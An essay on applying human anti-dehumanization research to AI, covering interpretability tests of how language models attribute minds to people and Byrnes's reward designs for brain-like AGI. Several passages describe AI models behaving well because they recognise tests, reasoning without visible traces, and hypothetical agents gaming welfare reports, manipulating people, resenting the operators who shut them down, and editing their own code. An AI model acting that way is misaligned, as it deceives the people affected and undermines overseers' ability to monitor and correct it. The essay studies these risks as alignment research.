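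Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another team at Anthropic was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since advice can carry over further than copied behaviour and still fail in many situations. But a model trained to care about one group may not care about the next. To find out, researchers would have to leave some groups and situations out of the training and then test the model on them.

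### What would show that a model attributes more mind?

Suppose a model rates homeless people's capacity to plan at 4 out of 7 before training and 6 after. It may now represent a homeless person as someone with plans, or it may have learned only that its developers reward a 6. In the second case, it may still ignore those plans when a city asks it to decide where to put a shelter. People can give polite answers too, but training can teach a model the polite answer directly, thousands of times.

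A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It scored 0% on Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour, but it had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested. The models tested by Kutasov and colleagues had finished their basic training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so they could not have read about them, but they might still have found the stories artificial.

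Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher could count how often that reasoning mentions what people want or feel, similar to counting mental-state words in people's descriptions. But this measure is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model could consider or disregard someone's fear without writing about it.

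The more direct approach is to look at the model's activations. Researchers could write pairs of stories that differ only in whether a character knows, wants or fears something, and look for a pattern of activations that distinguishes them. They could then measure how strongly the pattern appears while the model does a task that doesn't involve questions about minds, such as ranking housing applications. If the pattern is weaker for refugees than for local residents with the same needs, the model may be attributing less mind to refugees. If an intervention works, this gap should shrink, including for groups that the training material did not mention.

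The pattern might only track words about feelings. To test this, researchers can strengthen or suppress it inside the model and see whether the model's decisions change. If suppressing it stops applicants' needs from affecting those decisions but leaves the model's grammar and arithmetic intact, that is good evidence that the model uses the pattern to take account of minds. Harris and Fiske could record activity in the medial prefrontal cortex but could not turn it up or down. None of this requires the model to have feelings, because the question is how it represents people's feelings.

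Some of the necessary tools exist. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved *Jacobian lens*, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in text, but some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. The new version groups activations into clusters, calculates a table for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In preliminary results, it recovers the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text.

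Such tools could show that a model has represented "afraid" while reading about an applicant, even if its answer never mentions fear. The tests of simulated contact, multiple perspectives and self-other overlap did not measure this. The overlap experiments measured only how similar the model's activations were for self and other, and that similarity could be the same whether the model represented both as having minds or neither.

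## Which of them could be built into a humanlike AGI?

Training a language model on good advice can improve its behaviour without giving it any lasting reason to care about people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, would start with the reward that an AI learns from. He studies a hypothetical *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) that learns through *reinforcement learning*, roughly as he thinks the brain does. It receives a numerical reward as it acts, and comes to want whatever has tended to precede a high one. Its developers write the code that calculates the reward, and *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (Byrnes 2022, revised 2026) describes the option of putting edited versions of human social instincts into that code.

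Nobody has built a *humanlike AGI* of this kind. Experiments on people would be a direct guide to its behaviour only if it resembled a person in every respect. Byrnes expects it won't, partly because it is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Still, each of the four interventions has a counterpart among the *design levers*, the features of an AGI's input, training experience, reward or memory that developers can set. Common-humanity framing probably gains the most from being built into software, because code can make permanent an effect that a reminder produces in people for only a few minutes.

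### A circuit for compassion and spite

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex and several other areas learn from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits that genes specify, including those that issue rewards. But a learned idea such as "my friend is upset" is a pattern of activity without a label, so it is unclear how a genetically fixed circuit could recognize it and respond.

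Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person". Other circuits learn which thoughts tend to accompany this signal, so a friend's name can later switch it on even when the friend is absent. The signal also draws attention away from one's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second, so if the idea of pain is active at that moment, it probably concerns the other person. Circuits that learned about pain from one's own injuries can then respond to someone else's pain.

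The reaction then depends on a friend-or-enemy setting. If the person counts as a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their pain is unpleasant, while both effects reverse for an enemy. The reaction is stronger when the encounter feels more important. Byrnes guesses that the setting shifts toward "friend" when thoughts of someone coincide with good experiences, such as getting food from them when hungry.

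The same circuit can produce a desire to be liked, because people often pay most attention to someone who is looking at them. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) therefore distinguishes four kinds of reward.

| How I see the other person | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: I want them to be happy | *Approval Reward*: I want them to like and admire me |
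| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: I want them to suffer | *Provocation Reward*: I want to pick a fight |

The circuit responds only to what others seem to feel, not directly to what they think or see. In the terms of Gray and colleagues, it covers experience but not agency. If an agent ruins someone's plans and she never finds out, she feels nothing the circuit could respond to.

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learning, but calls the compassion circuit itself speculative. Nobody has identified the cells that would hold the friend-or-enemy setting. The theory is also hard to refute. When a reader proposed experiments, Byrnes replied that he could explain either a positive or negative correlation between stage fright and looking at the audience's eyes.

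The same reader cited a survey from Afghanistan in which 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. That figure is surprisingly high if people find their enemies' suffering rewarding. Byrnes answers that people can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend within a second or two, depending on what they notice, and that some take pride in compassion. That may be so, but if people can switch so quickly, his explanation predicts little unless someone also specifies what causes the switch.

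Developers could build such a circuit even if Byrnes is wrong about the brain, but they would then have less reason to expect it to produce humanlike behaviour.

### A numerical illustration

The formula below simplifies Byrnes's diagrams, and all the numbers are invented:

R = P × F × W

R is the reward the agent gets from another person's welfare. P is how strongly the agent recognizes that person as a person, from 0 to 1. F is the friend-or-enemy weight, from -1 to 1, and its size here also reflects how important the person seems. W is how well the agent believes the person is doing, from -10 (agony) to 10 (bliss).

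| Situation | P | F | W | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is happy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 3.6 |
| A friend is in agony | 0.9 | 0.8 | -10 | -7.2 |
| A friend is in agony, but the agent isn't thinking of them | 0 | 0.8 | -10 | 0 |
| Someone the agent neither likes nor dislikes is in agony | 0.9 | 0 | -10 | 0 |
| An enemy is in agony | 0.9 | -0.5 | -10 | 4.5 |
| An enemy whom the agent hardly sees as a person is in agony | 0.1 | -0.5 | -10 | 0.5 |

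When either P or F is zero, the agent is indifferent to another's agony. When F is negative, the agent finds that agony rewarding, and seeing the enemy more fully as a person raises the reward from 0.5 to 4.5. An intervention that raises only P could therefore make a hostile agent crueller. Manne makes a related point about people in *Humanism*, arguing that social circumstances often explain cruelty better than a failure to recognize common humanity does.

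In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes concludes that developers can and should leave out the two enemy rewards. In the formula, this means replacing any negative F with zero. The agent would then no longer enjoy an enemy's agony, but it would not mind it either. For the agent to care, F needs a minimum above zero. With a minimum of 0.3, the enemy's agony would produce a reward of

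0.9 × 0.3 × -10 = -2.7.

Removing hostility from an AGI might make it less inclined to stop others from doing harm. In the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces the urge to punish rule-breakers partly to seeing them as enemies.

### When looking away is cheaper than helping

Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail. An observer may not think about the sufferer at all, notice only a deformity and not a person, see the sufferer as an enemy, see them as unimportant, or believe that they are fine. The observer has a motive to fail in any of these ways, because another person's pain is unpleasant to think about. Similarly, people who expected empathy to be exhausting attributed less mind to a homeless man.

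The formula shows how strong that motive can be. Suppose the agent can reduce its friend's agony from -10 to -2. Its reward rises from -7.2 to

0.9 × 0.8 × -2 = -1.44.

If the agent stops thinking about the friend, its reward rises to 0. Looking away therefore gives it more reward than any help that leaves the friend suffering, even if helping requires no sacrifice. Stronger sympathy makes this worse, since raising F from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the gain from looking away from 3.6 to 7.2. Byrnes makes a similar point by analogy with a park visitor, who might pick up one piece of litter but will leave if litter covers the ground.

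He thinks people help partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion. Anxiety also keeps their attention on a problem, and people may have a separate drive to think about one another. He suggests making an AGI find it rewarding to pay attention to people, but it could get that reward by watching contented people.

Developers could also take P out of the agent's control. A separate program would work out whom an action affects and keep the last estimate of each person's welfare until new evidence arrived. Forgetting the friend would then leave the reward at -7.2. The agent could still avoid finding out about suffering, for example by choosing a plan that produces no reports from the people affected. To check for this, researchers could repeatedly offer it two equally efficient plans, only one of which would reveal how those people were doing, and count how often it chose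 the other.

### Individuation through the agent's input

An AGI that allocates flood relief might receive a list of household numbers and damage estimates. Detectors for faces and voices would find nothing there, so P could be close to zero for everyone on the list. Developers could add names, photographs and a few sentences about each family. If this raised P from 0.1 to 0.9 for a family in agony with F at 0.8, the reward would change from -0.8 to -7.2.

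Personal tweets led people to see more mind in a political opponent, but not to think better of her party. An AGI might likewise care more about families with detailed files without caring more about other families. People with little information on file, such as recent migrants, would then be at a disadvantage. Giving every file the same amount of detail would help only people who have a file.

Personal details could also weaken a loyalty that developers want to keep. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a sentence of personal detail led participants to give more to political opponents but less to their own side. Suppose an AGI starts with F at 0.6 for all humans and 0.2 for other AI systems, and recognizes both fully, so P is 1. It must choose between a plan that lowers a human's welfare by 5 points and one that lowers an AI system's welfare by 8. Harming the human would reduce the AGI's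 reward by 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 and harming the AI system would reduce it by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so it protects the human. If personal details move the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, the reductions become 2.25 and 2.8, and it protects the AI system.

Similarity might push the weights further in that direction. Similarity mattered more to participants when they had a personal sentence to read, and an AGI may find that it has more in common with other AI systems than with people. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether those systems can suffer. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGIs would be conscious, so he could not dismiss the agent's concern for them as a simple error. Developers who want to protect humans first could let personal details change P while keeping F for humans fixed.

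### Contact as training experience

To build in contact, developers could have the AGI cooperate with many people during training and adjust F after each encounter. Contact had a small benefit in human trials. People's beliefs about a whole group changed more when they met several of its members, so the AGI should change partners often. The order of the encounters may also matter if unexpected help has the largest effect early on.

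Live contact would be slow. Byrnes considers an AGI that learns a thousand times faster than a person. It would get twenty years of experience in about a week, but two thousand hours of conversation at human speed would take twelve weeks, unless many copies talked to different people and pooled what they learned. A developer who skipped the conversations would have a large head start. Byrnes therefore suggests relying mostly on video, which software can speed up. Video could train sympathy but not the desire for approval, because nobody on the screen is thinking about the agent.

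Real contact also includes conflict. Byrnes gives the example of two sisters, one of whom wants pizza and the other sushi. Each makes the other's evening slightly worse, so each moves a little toward "enemy" in the other's eyes. An AGI's operators may refuse its requests, correct its work or shut it down, so they might move toward "enemy" faster than anyone else. If F depends entirely on experience, the AGI could care least about the people responsible for controlling it. Setting a minimum for F would prevent this.

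Concern that an AGI learns through contact could also fade. In Byrnes's account, a desire lasts only while it continues to predict reward. Imagine that F starts at 0.8 and that the agent's later work gives it no reward for caring about people. If F falls by 10% a month, after a year it is

0.8 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.23.

Byrnes compares this to children who behave as their parents wish until they move to a distant city. An AGI keeps learning after training, so its reward code and later surroundings should eventually matter more than its early training. He adds that early training could still have permanent effects if the AGI soon did something irreversible or edited its own code to preserve its desires.

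Developers could stop F from changing once training ends, but Byrnes finds both stopping it and letting it change unacceptable, and he has no solution. In his view, an agent that keeps learning from signals of what is good will eventually meet situations in which those signals no longer match what its developers meant. If it stops learning from them, its ideas about the world will keep changing while the old lessons stay attached to concepts that no longer mean the same thing. Periodic contact with new people, together with a fixed minimum for F, would at least slow the fading.

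### Perspective-taking inside the reward

To calculate the reward, an AGI needs an estimate of W, how well someone is doing. People make this estimate partly by using their own feelings as a template. An AGI without a body may have no hunger or cold to draw on, so developers would have to give it humanlike emotions or find another source. Byrnes leans toward letting it watch many people, finding the patterns in its network that represent emotions, and connecting them to the reward. This would require more reliable versions of the tools researchers now use to identify concepts inside language models.

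An agent that imagines how it would feel in someone's place may be wrong about how that person feels. Byrnes warns that sympathy can lead one person to want someone else to be in situations that only the first person would enjoy. Asking should be more accurate than imagining, as it was in the human experiments, so an AGI should ask people how they are and what they want, and update W from their answers.

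If the reward depends on people's answers, the agent can gain by changing what they say. Suppose a man's welfare is -4, but the agent persuades him to report 6. With P at 0.9 and F at 0.8, an honest report would produce a reward of -2.88, while the false one produces 4.32. The better the agent understands him, the easier this is. People who took a competitor's perspective also became more willing to deceive. Byrnes expects an AGI that wants immediate approval to flatter people, and one that wants their approval in the long run to brainwash them.

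Anyone who convincingly fakes distress can also manipulate an agent that cares about people's feelings. Making the agent suspicious of distress would protect it from this but also lead it to ignore people who really are suffering.

An agent whose only goal was to raise W would be dangerous even if it estimated W accurately. Byrnes thinks an AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because that would keep W high. He hopes Approval Reward would counteract this, since people who want others' approval tend to respect their wishes. A simpler protection might be to measure W partly by whether people get what they chose when they had accurate information. W would then also fall when someone's plans were ruined, which a measure of feelings misses. Developers would still need a judge of what counts as accurate information, and the agent would have a motive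 to influence that judge.

### Common humanity as a default in memory

One reader of *Social drives 2* suggested that a stranger starts near zero on the friend-or-enemy scale. If so, an AGI would be indifferent to nearly all of the billions of people it never meets. The equivalent of appealing to common humanity would be to store a positive default in the AGI's memory, for example F = 0.3 for any human it knows nothing else about.

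Brief appeals to common humanity have had mixed results in people, but those results may be weak evidence of how a default stored in an AGI would work. A person hears the message once and may forget or disagree with it, whereas the AGI's code would apply the default every time.

It would apply only to whatever the AGI classified as human, though. A detector that relies on faces and voices could miss a woman who appears only as a number in a medical database, yet respond to a cartoon or a talking doll. According to Byrnes, Blake Lemoine made this second error when, as a Google engineer, he tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. If the training videos came mostly from rich countries, the AGI might also learn a narrow idea of what humans are like, as people may when they assume humanity resembles their own group.

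Byrnes would tune the AGI to care about people in particular, and animals would benefit because people want them treated well. He notes that people mostly want this "when it's costless", so animals would have little protection when it isn't.

A positive default does not by itself make the AGI give more weight to harms that affect more people. Suppose it thinks about a famine affecting a million people as one thought about a crowd, with P at 0.2, F at 0.3 and W at -8. The reward is -0.48. A friend's toothache, with P at 0.9, F at 0.8 and W at -2, produces -1.44, so the AGI would attend to the toothache first. People show a similar numbness to large numbers. Byrnes attributes it to distance, because a news report about an earthquake is several steps removed from the faces and voices that trigger the circuit directly.

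Developers could multiply the famine's reward by the number of people, which gives -480,000. But the total would then outweigh almost any individual's objections, and the agent might sacrifice or drug people whenever that improved the sum. Byrnes reasons that very strong sympathy would lead to a ruthless pursuit of pleasure and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. He doesn't know what that strength is, and the argument doesn't guarantee that a safe setting exists. Developers could instead let the AGI consider how many people are affected when it compares policies, and use rules rather than instincts to forbid it to do certain things to anyone.

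### The case for a direct rule

If developers have to add so many defaults and limits, they might do better to give the AGI a direct goal or rule that protects people. Human social instincts produce dehumanization as well as compassion, and a rule against harming people need not mention friends or enemies. Developers can also read a rule and test whether the agent follows it.

In a passage that Byrnes quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument against the idea that loving human parents could raise a kind AI. He writes that "unconditional niceness" is easier to program than niceness that depends on a good upbringing. Children respond to kindness because they inherit the machinery for it, which developers would have to write themselves for an AI. The argument is strongest against relying on contact alone. Byrnes agrees with it, so he wants to build the instincts first.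 But the friend-or-enemy setting also makes kindness conditional, so by the same argument developers have a reason to fix that setting at a positive value.

Safe motives may not need to be humanlike. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* says that people will find it harder to predict how alien motives apply in a new situation, but that it is somewhat reassuring how well existing AI systems already carry good behaviour into new situations.

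Byrnes replies in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that a powerful reinforcement learner tends to turn a harmless rule into a ruthless goal. If it loses reward when someone discovers a lie, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". A goal of making people happy may lead it to drug them by force. He also does not know how to make such an agent want to achieve a complicated goal written in ordinary language. People are at least evidence that social instincts sometimes produce kindness, but there is no comparable example for an AGI with a directly specified goal.

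Byrnes places more hope in Approval Reward, which he discusses in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). If a developer secretly rewards a robot whenever he sees it following rules, the robot learns to want him to notice when it does. But a person with Approval Reward can feel proud of following a rule when nobody is watching, because the reward responds to her own thoughts about what she is doing. A reinforcement-learning AGI would have nothing like this unless its developers wrote it into the reward, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that.

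Pride may also be less dependable than it sounds. One reader of that post said he had replaced the people whose approval he imagined with a fictional character he chose, and then felt proud of selfish acts. An AGI that could edit its own memory might do this more thoroughly. People may also behave well partly because they fear being caught, which a very powerful AGI would have little reason to fear. Byrnes thinks some forms of pride could survive such an imbalance of power, but only if developers get the design right.

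His objection to simple rules also applies to a minimum weight for humans. An agent that loses reward whenever a human suffers could gain by classifying fewer beings as human. The minimum would protect people only if the agent could not alter the program that classifies beings as human, and preventing such changes becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable.

An AGI could have both instincts and rules, and Byrnes recommends research on both. Rules could limit what the AGI may do to anyone, while instincts could give it a reason not to look for loopholes. Competition might lead companies to remove either one, since an agent without the rules or the generous instincts might be more profitable.

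All of this assumes that developers themselves have to write the social instincts. If AGI develops from language models, it will start with habits learned from human writing, including some that resemble a desire for approval. Training such a model on the reasons for treating people well, as Anthropic did with Claude's constitution, is more like teaching it a rule than building in an instinct. Byrnes takes no position on whether the inherited habits would last as the models become more powerful, because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI.
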